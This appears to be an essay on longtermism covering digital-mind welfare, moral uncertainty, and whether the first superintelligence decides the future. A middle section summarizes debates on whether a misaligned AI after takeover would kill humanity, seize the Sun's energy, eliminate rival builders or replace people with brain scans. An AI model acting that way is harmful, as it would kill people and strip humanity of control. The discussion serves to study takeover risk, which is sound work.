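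The usual reply is that a brain is conscious because of what its parts do. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with artificial parts that sent exactly the same signals, you would behave as before and still say that you could see colours. If only biological cells can be conscious, your experience would fade or vanish at some point during the operation, but you would be unable to say so. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, though it is not impossible.

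For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) collected forecasts from 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers who work on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey counted only computer systems that had subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

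The median respondent thought there was a 90 per cent chance that such systems were possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone would ever create one. The median probability that one would exist was 20 per cent for 2030, 50 per cent for 2050 and 65 per cent for 2100. Respondents also estimated how quickly the total welfare capacity of digital minds would grow after the first one appeared, on the assumption that it was a machine-learning system created by 2040:

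| Total welfare capacity equal to | Median estimate | Average, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few people expected very slow growth. Caviola and Saad warn that people who already took digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part. The AI specialists' median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was 50 per cent, while the median among the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven, was 15 per cent. The survey is good evidence that informed people find conscious computers plausible, but it can't show that they are right about what makes something conscious.

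Even a sceptic might have to give digital minds a great deal of weight. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that computers can be conscious, and that a million digital minds exist for every organism with a mind. If each would have as much welfare as an organism, then for every unit of biological welfare the expected digital welfare is

0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000.

Organisms account for about 0.001 per cent of the expected total welfare. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the digital minds feel nothing, in which case organisms account for all the welfare that exists. Averaged over the two possibilities, the organisms' share is about 90 per cent.

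The first figure is useful to someone who wants to create as much expected welfare as possible. The second is about how much of the universe's welfare will probably be biological. Someone could accept both and say that the most is at stake with digital minds, even though organisms will probably be the only beings who matter.

The example assumes that either all the digital minds are conscious or none are. This assumption fits Pearce's objection, which applies to every digital computer, but other doubts concern particular designs. If there were thousands of designs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being conscious, about a tenth of the digital minds would almost certainly be conscious, and organisms would hold only about 0.001 per cent of the welfare.

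Many people distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough number can outweigh any improbability. Suppose the chance that computers can be conscious were one in a billion, and there were 10¹⁵ digital minds for each organism. The expected digital welfare would be a million units for each biological one, even higher than before. Nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, yet the two estimates give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand. Anyone who wanted our resources could also invent a story with an even larger number to lay claim to them.

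Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, would let a factory dismiss a serious danger on paper by dividing it into thousands of tiny risks. The objection is also much weaker at 10 per cent, since people insure their houses against fires far less likely than that.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar difficulty for someone who isn't sure whether it is good to create happy new beings. Under some methods for handling moral uncertainty, we should give all our resources to super-beneficiaries even if we think this is probably a mistake. They find it more plausible that we should keep at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think it would probably be better to give everything to digital minds.

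Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who cared only about total welfare would lose almost nothing. Humans would also do very well, since 0.01 per cent of the affectable universe is about two million galaxies, or one for every 5,000 people if there were ten billion of us. If people controlled those galaxies, biological life would still influence the long-run future, though it would be a tiny minority with very little of the total welfare. The harder problem, they say, is making sure that the larger party keeps to the agreement.

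### Would a superintelligence spare the Earth?

An AI that had no use for people might still leave them alone if doing so took very few resources. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares expecting a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will pay. Yudkowsky argues that even with the rest of the solar system available, an AI would have no reason to spare the Earth unless it wanted the Earth to survive. If it did want people to live, keeping them alive would take very little energy. Eight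 billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Working for an AI might not secure people a share of the Earth's sunlight, because the AI might gain more from using the sunlight itself than from anything people could make with it. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but many owners found that a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its hay. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky replies that this assumes both countries will continue to exist.

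In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun. If it took all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, so the AI could be safer if it got rid of them. Soares accepts that many horses are still alive because people like them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI feel that way about humans.

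In a comment on the post, Christiano agrees that an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but thinks the chance is closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent. He estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because it would have to build its industry in a way that kept the Earth habitable. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

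Christiano's range seems reasonable given Ord's calculations about the expanding universe. If three galaxies become unreachable each year, a month's delay would lose the AI a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 80 billion of the affectable universe. It would lose far less by giving up the sunlight, which comes from only one of the many stars it could use.

Christiano argues that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a very slight wish to do so could decide whether they survive. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, honouring gods they don't believe in and many other things. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less about the civilisation that created it. But a slight wish to see humans dead would be just as decisive.

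Soares replied that he hadn't thought deeply about the question, because he was more concerned about the rest of the universe. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he thought it might build an improved version of humanity and discard the original, much as people who want to preserve nature might redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffer. Others on the forum replied that an AI that really wanted to help people would notice that they hated its plan.

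An AI might also prefer that humans survive but be unwilling to give up what that requires, as *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* argues. Suppose that an AI values humanity's survival as much as a tenth of a galaxy filled with whatever it wants most. If saving humanity meant waiting a month, the AI would lose a quarter of a galaxy, so it would not wait. One respondent agrees for AIs that care only about how the universe ends up, but expects that others would make small sacrifices as the need arose, much as a person might step around a snail.

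An AI competing with others could lose much more by sparing people. Christiano thinks humans are most likely to die because several AIs are fighting one another. A delay of a few days would hardly change the total resources available, but an AI could lose its share to rivals in that time. Weaker AIs might also kill people to gain control. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, so he is less worried about long wars between AIs. If he is right about premise 2, the winner could spare the Earth more easily than any of several rivals could.

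Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates about an 85 per cent chance that misaligned AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 70 per cent chance that they would have such a motive and that it would be enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, it estimates that a takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. A commenter who accepted much of the reasoning gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care at all, and there is no direct evidence to settle the disagreement.

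In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects more extreme results, with either few deaths or complete extinction. He thinks people would fight back if AI-run industry gradually made the planet uninhabitable, unless the AIs had taken all power from them almost at once.

Some ways of keeping people alive would save very little other life. Redwood Research thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. An AI unwilling to use that much could let the oceans boil and keep people in shelters, or it could scan their brains and run the scans on computers, perhaps with only a trillionth of its resources. People disagree about whether anyone would survive as a scan, but no organisms would be left. An AI that cared very slightly about people and not at all about forests might well choose the scans.

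## Is the first superintelligence the only event that matters?

A very slight preference in the first superintelligence might decide whether the Earth keeps its forests, its people, or only scans of its people. That would make its creation one of the most important events in history, but the scenario includes the stronger claim that no other event matters. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs gave mammals their chance, but the fall of Rome still depended on later events.

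### How much would the transition explain?

One way to test the word "only" is to ask how much of our uncertainty about the future would disappear once we knew how the transition had turned out. Let *V* be the value of the long-run future, on a scale from 0 for an empty universe to 1 for the best that anyone could realistically hope for. Let *T* be the way the transition turns out. The variance of *V*, which measures how widely the possibilities are spread, has two parts:

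Var(*V*) = Var(E[*V* | *T*]) + E[Var(*V* | *T*)].

The first part comes from differences in the future's average value between possible results of the transition. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain once we knew the result. If the first part makes up nearly all of the total, later events add very little uncertainty.

Suppose that the transition is equally likely to fail or succeed. Failure gives a value of 0. Success gives 0.2 or 1.0 with equal probability, depending on what people decide later. The average after success is 0.6, and the overall average is 0.3. The first part of the variance is therefore

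½(0 − 0.3)² + ½(0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09.

After failure no uncertainty remains. After success the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and success happens half the time, so the second part is 0.08. The transition explains 0.09/0.17, or about 53 per cent, of the variance, and later decisions explain the other 47 per cent. Small changes to the example give very different answers:

| Change to the example | Share explained by the transition |
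|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Success gives 0.8 or 1.0 | 98% |
| Failure has only a 10 per cent chance | 18% |
| Success gives −1 or 1 | 0% |

In the last row, −1 stands for a future as bad as the best one is good, perhaps because it contains vast numbers of suffering minds. The average after success is then 0, the same as after failure, so the transition explains none of the variance. But it determines whether anything good or terrible can happen. The transition can therefore be important even when its share of the variance is low.

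The example also assumes that failure leaves nothing of value, but another species or an alien civilisation might replace an extinct humanity. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that preventing extinction could be worth 75 per cent less than it seems if the replacement would be about as good as we are. If failure in the original example had a 75 per cent chance of leading to such a replacement, the transition would explain only about 3 per cent of the variance. This reasoning applies only to an extinction that leaves no AI behind.

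MacAskill estimates that the variance will fall by about a third this century, so the transition would account for much less of it than in the original example. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction and disempowerment by AI, so those two together account for less than a sixth of the total variance. But his other causes include institutions that AI enforces and a global concentration of power, and the first superintelligence might bring about either. A defender who counted all his causes as part of the transition could attribute the full third to it. MacAskill cites a forecast of a 90 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2100. If the whole fall came from the cases in which it does arrive, the variance would fall by about 37 per cent in those cases.

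His estimate is an average over the many ways this century could go. It would be correct if this century had a one in three chance of settling everything and otherwise settled nothing. So his estimate could be right even if the scenario comes true.

### Events before the transition

An earlier event can matter a great deal even if it affects the far future only by changing how the transition turns out. Suppose a treaty raised the chance of success in the original example from 50 to 55 per cent. It would add 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the expected value of the future, a gain of a tenth. Improving the odds would be worth more if the transition were more decisive. If success always gave a value of 1, so that nothing remained open afterwards, the same treaty would add 0.05.

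Who builds the first superintelligence could change those odds. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the project that builds it could become something like a world government without anyone planning this. The project's staff would have to align the system with something, such as a written constitution or a chain of command. Where the constitution was unclear, the project's governing board would probably have the last word. The board might later hand power to outsiders, but that would also be its decision. A dispute over board seats years before the system exists could therefore affect billions of galaxies.

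Countries that will never build a superintelligence could still influence how one is governed. Taiwan, the Netherlands and others that help to make chips could demand a say, because the leading project couldn't quickly build factories of its own.

The future might even be decided before the first superintelligence arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a small group could seize a country with the help of AI well short of superintelligence. The group would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. In that case, the coup would be the decisive event, and superintelligence would only make its result last.

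Wars and pandemics could have lasting effects without killing everyone. MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun, and that a catastrophe could destroy democracies. He also expects the survivors to be less trusting and less open-minded. If they built the first superintelligence a decade after the catastrophe, they might give it harsher values or fight over it. These are guesses, and a catastrophe could also push countries to cooperate, as the two world wars did. But if MacAskill is right, preventing a pandemic that would kill a tenth of humanity could improve the far future as well as save 800 million lives.

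Agreements to slow development could give people more time to make these decisions. In 1962 American leaders had 13 days to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later said that they would probably have taken far more risks if they had only had 24 hours to decide. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into ten years, a similar crisis sped up by the same factor would last about 31 hours.

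Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of building the first superintelligence and controlling everything. Its rival offers it 20 per cent of the world's resources whoever wins. If the country's satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, the offer would be worth √0.2, or about 0.45, on a scale where controlling everything is worth 1, while the gamble would be worth only 0.2. Once the rival had won, however, it would gain nothing by making the offer. The two countries would also need a way to make the winner keep the agreement, and nobody has one yet.

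### Events after the transition

A superintelligence that obeyed a parliament, or shared power with others, would leave some very large questions open, including how to divide the stars. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that whoever settles a star system may be able to defend it indefinitely, so the first division could last. If settlers kept whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups at the time would own nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest. A committee looking for a fair rule might choose a bad one. Owners could later trade or give away some of their stars, but their initial share would still limit what they could end up with.

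People could postpone this decision by agreeing not to send settlers beyond the solar system for a while. If they waited a century, about 300 galaxies out of 20 billion would become unreachable. That would be a small loss if the century helped them find a better rule, but they would have to stop anyone from leaving early.

Decades after the first superintelligence arrives, a parliament might also pass laws on which beliefs and desires designers may build into new minds. These laws could affect more minds than any earlier law. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship of the far future might need no surveillance at all, because the dictator could design his subjects to love him. A free society could make a less obvious mistake by designing each new generation to hold the moral beliefs popular at the time.

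People may also edit their own minds to protect a religious faith, or because they feel social pressure to make themselves permanently incapable of holding a hated opinion. Even a small change could be hard to undo if it included a desire to keep it. For example, someone who made themselves want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, would have no wish to change back.

A society that wanted to avoid such mistakes could make its early decisions temporary. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States in the project, and replaced them with permanent ones about nine years later. A time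 limit in calendar years could be far too long for digital minds. Minds that thought a thousand times as fast as people would experience 20,000 years under a 20-year law, so MacAskill suggests that some laws could expire after a set amount of computing.

As a defender of the scenario can point out, the first superintelligence would still have decided whether to allow all this if it were a singleton, but allowing a choice is different from making it. If the superintelligence enforces whatever the parliament decides, the result depends on the parliament. If it has fixed goals of its own and uses the parliament for show, the transition settles everything important and explains nearly all the variance.

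The transition may also have no single decisive moment. A government could reach "lock-in escape velocity" by using each period of secure power to prepare for a longer one, and MacAskill thinks this may already be possible. If each of ten steps removed a fifth of the remaining variance in how the future turns out, only about 11 per cent would be left (0.8¹⁰). The future would then be nearly settled, although no step had removed more than 20 per cent of the original variance, and the first superintelligence might be just one of those steps.

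### Do we live at the most influential time?

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that we are probably not among the most influential people who will ever live. He measures people's influence by the expected good they can do with a unit of resources if they spend it directly instead of investing it.

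His main argument is about probability. If humanity settles even a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people may still be to come. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of that population. Your chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be one in 100 million.

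Strong evidence could overcome such a low starting point, but to raise a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten, it would have to be about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. MacAskill says that a typical successful clinical trial provides a ratio of about three, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI can do much better. If you dealt a pack of cards and found them in perfect order, he says, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled it. He thinks we should be similarly suspicious of our reasoning if we conclude that we live at the most important moment in history.

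He adds that people have become more influential over time because they know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and had no idea how long humanity might last. We would rather that person had saved money for us than spent it on improving the far future. People 200 years from now may feel the same way about us. If we invested our money for them at a real return of 5 per cent a year, they would have about 17,000 times as much to spend.

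MacAskill acknowledged contrary evidence. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can influence everyone. Economic growth is also unusually fast and can't continue for long on a historical scale. After 10,000 years of growth at 2 per cent a year, the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Both facts suggest that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, but not specifically within our lifetimes.

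Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has changed Parfit's claim. Parfit thought our time was important because humanity might not survive it, while MacAskill's version assumes a vast future population. If *N* is the number of people, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, which is not the same as 1 divided by the average of *N*. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the average of 1/*N* is at least 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lower figure.

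The correction helps Parfit's claim more than the scenario, because nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The correction would still help the scenario if the superintelligence filled the galaxies with machines that feel nothing. If only conscious beings count, the total population would then be small, so it would be less surprising to find yourself among its most influential members.

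Another difficulty came up in an online discussion of Buck's reply to MacAskill. Some decisive events can happen only once, because an early lock-in or catastrophe prevents a later one. Suppose each century has a 1 per cent chance of locking in the future if no earlier century has done so. Our century then has a 1 per cent chance of being the one that does, while the five-hundredth has less than 0.01 per cent. Sharing the chance equally among a million centuries would give ours only one in a million. MacAskill accepts that early lock-in is possible, but he treats it as a reason to discount later centuries and leaves it out of his measure of influence.

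Mogensen also questions the comparison with 1600. People now need to know whether spending does more good than investing. If the value of both has risen at the same rate since 1600, that rise gives no reason to prefer either. MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing is also unclear. He counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count work that changes a society's values as spending.

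MacAskill has since changed his mind about much of this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that people who reasoned about how particular technologies work made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI than people who expected past trends to continue. He admits he compared their predictions only informally, and that expert forecasters don't share many of his views. He also argues that the next five or ten years are special because AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once.

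The argument from probability concerns where we are in history, not whether history has a decisive event. If there is such an event, somebody has to live near it. The first superintelligence could arrive in 500 years and settle everything, and MacAskill's original argument would still have been right about us. An influential time can also contain more than one important event. In the interview, MacAskill says the coming decades are crucial because many decisions may have to be made quickly.

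### What should people work on?

Someone deciding how to help has to consider how much they can change as well as how much is at stake. In the original example, raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds 0.006 to the expected value of the future. A one-point increase in the chance that success leads to a future worth 1.0 instead of 0.2 adds 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.004. Work on the transition therefore does more good for each point gained, but anyone who could raise the later chance by two points with the same effort would do more good by working on that.

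*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some problems need work now, although many people would leave everything except alignment to an aligned superintelligence. It agrees that some work can wait. If AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, for example, it makes less sense to pay for more years of slow searching by hand. But people take years to negotiate treaties and set up institutions, so that work has to start earlier. The paper expected governments to reach major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the previous important one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

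Early action can also do harm. A space treaty signed now might prevent a much better one that people could write later with a superintelligence's help. Making people immortal might keep cruel rulers in power, or it might let people learn from centuries of mistakes. An event can greatly reduce the variance even if no one can tell beforehand whether it will make the future better or worse. MacAskill expects many of his own proposals to prove misguided, and some to do more harm than good.

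### People alive now

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its conclusions become extreme if nothing else counts. Bostrom estimates that one supercluster could hold 10³⁸ digital minds. Raising the chance of such a future by one in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10¹⁸ minds in expectation, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive, so a strict maximiser would have to let everyone on Earth die to achieve it.

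Most people think they have obligations to their children, their patients or a drowning stranger that no calculation of this sort can cancel. MacAskill himself says that philosophers have no good theory of how to value tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Although *How to Make the Future Better* considers only the long run, it tells readers to weigh all the effects of their actions when deciding what to do.

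On the simplest person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who would exist anyway. Creating a trillion happy digital minds would then improve nothing, and the fate of distant galaxies would hardly matter. The first superintelligence would still matter a lot, because it could kill people who are alive today. A 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover that killed half of all people on average would mean about 400 million expected deaths. Someone with this view would have good reason to work on AI safety, but also on malaria and pandemics.

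They might even want superintelligence sooner. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence could end disease and ageing, a year's delay would save lives overall only if it reduced the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.75 percentage points.

The simplest person-affecting view also implies that creating a trillion miserable minds would make nothing worse. Many people who like person-affecting views reject this and count future suffering but not future happiness. They would still care about distant galaxies, mainly to prevent suffering there.

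### Would a singleton leave anyone to care about?

The forum post *How singleton contradicts longtermism* argues that longtermists can't consistently expect both a singleton and a galaxy full of worthwhile lives. A singleton would regard any independent mind as a possible rival, so it would create as few as it could, and those would not need to be conscious. The post concludes that the universe would probably be morally empty.

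The first step is plausible for a singleton that wants only paperclips, but a singleton that wants happy minds would have a reason to make them. It could design them never to rebel, as MacAskill's dictator might. That would remove the danger, but it would raise doubts about how free those minds were.

Someone on the forum replied that if a singleton is likely, longtermists should try to make sure it shares human values, however poor the odds. The arithmetic supports this. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0, raising the chance of a good one from 5 to 6 per cent adds as much expected value as raising it from 50 to 51. So if an empty universe were the likely result, that would be bad news for longtermists, but it wouldn't show that they were wrong to care about the future.

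### Should animal advocates plan only for superintelligence?

Animal advocates disagree about how much of their present work would still matter after AGI. Some expect AI to make meat grown from cells cheaper than meat from animals, but think farming lobbies will get it banned, so the movement will still need campaigners and policy experts. Critics find this absurd, because an AI that could do the research needed to make this meat cheap could also campaign, lobby and write laws better than any person, and today's politics would not last. They think either AI progress slows down or the future becomes so strange that factory farming is no longer the main concern. They want advocates to campaign for a pause in AI development or work on making AI care about animals.

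The critics may underestimate how long institutions can lag behind technology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects companies to hand decisions to AI much faster than governments do, and new drugs to keep waiting for human trials. A ban on cultivated meat could similarly last for several years, though it is hard to see why it would last for a century.

Suppose a reform would keep ten million hens out of cages at any one time. If factory farming lasted another 20 years, the reform would prevent 200 million hen-years in cages. If superintelligence ended factory farming after five years, the reform would prevent 50 million. An advocate who thought the two equally likely would expect it to prevent 125 million, so the prospect of superintelligence would reduce the reform's expected value by three-eighths.

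Advocates who cared only about the long run could still do more expected good by slightly raising the chance that a superintelligence cares about animals than by getting hens out of cages. But nobody knows how to measure that chance or how a campaign would change it, while an inspector can count the hens that have been moved out.
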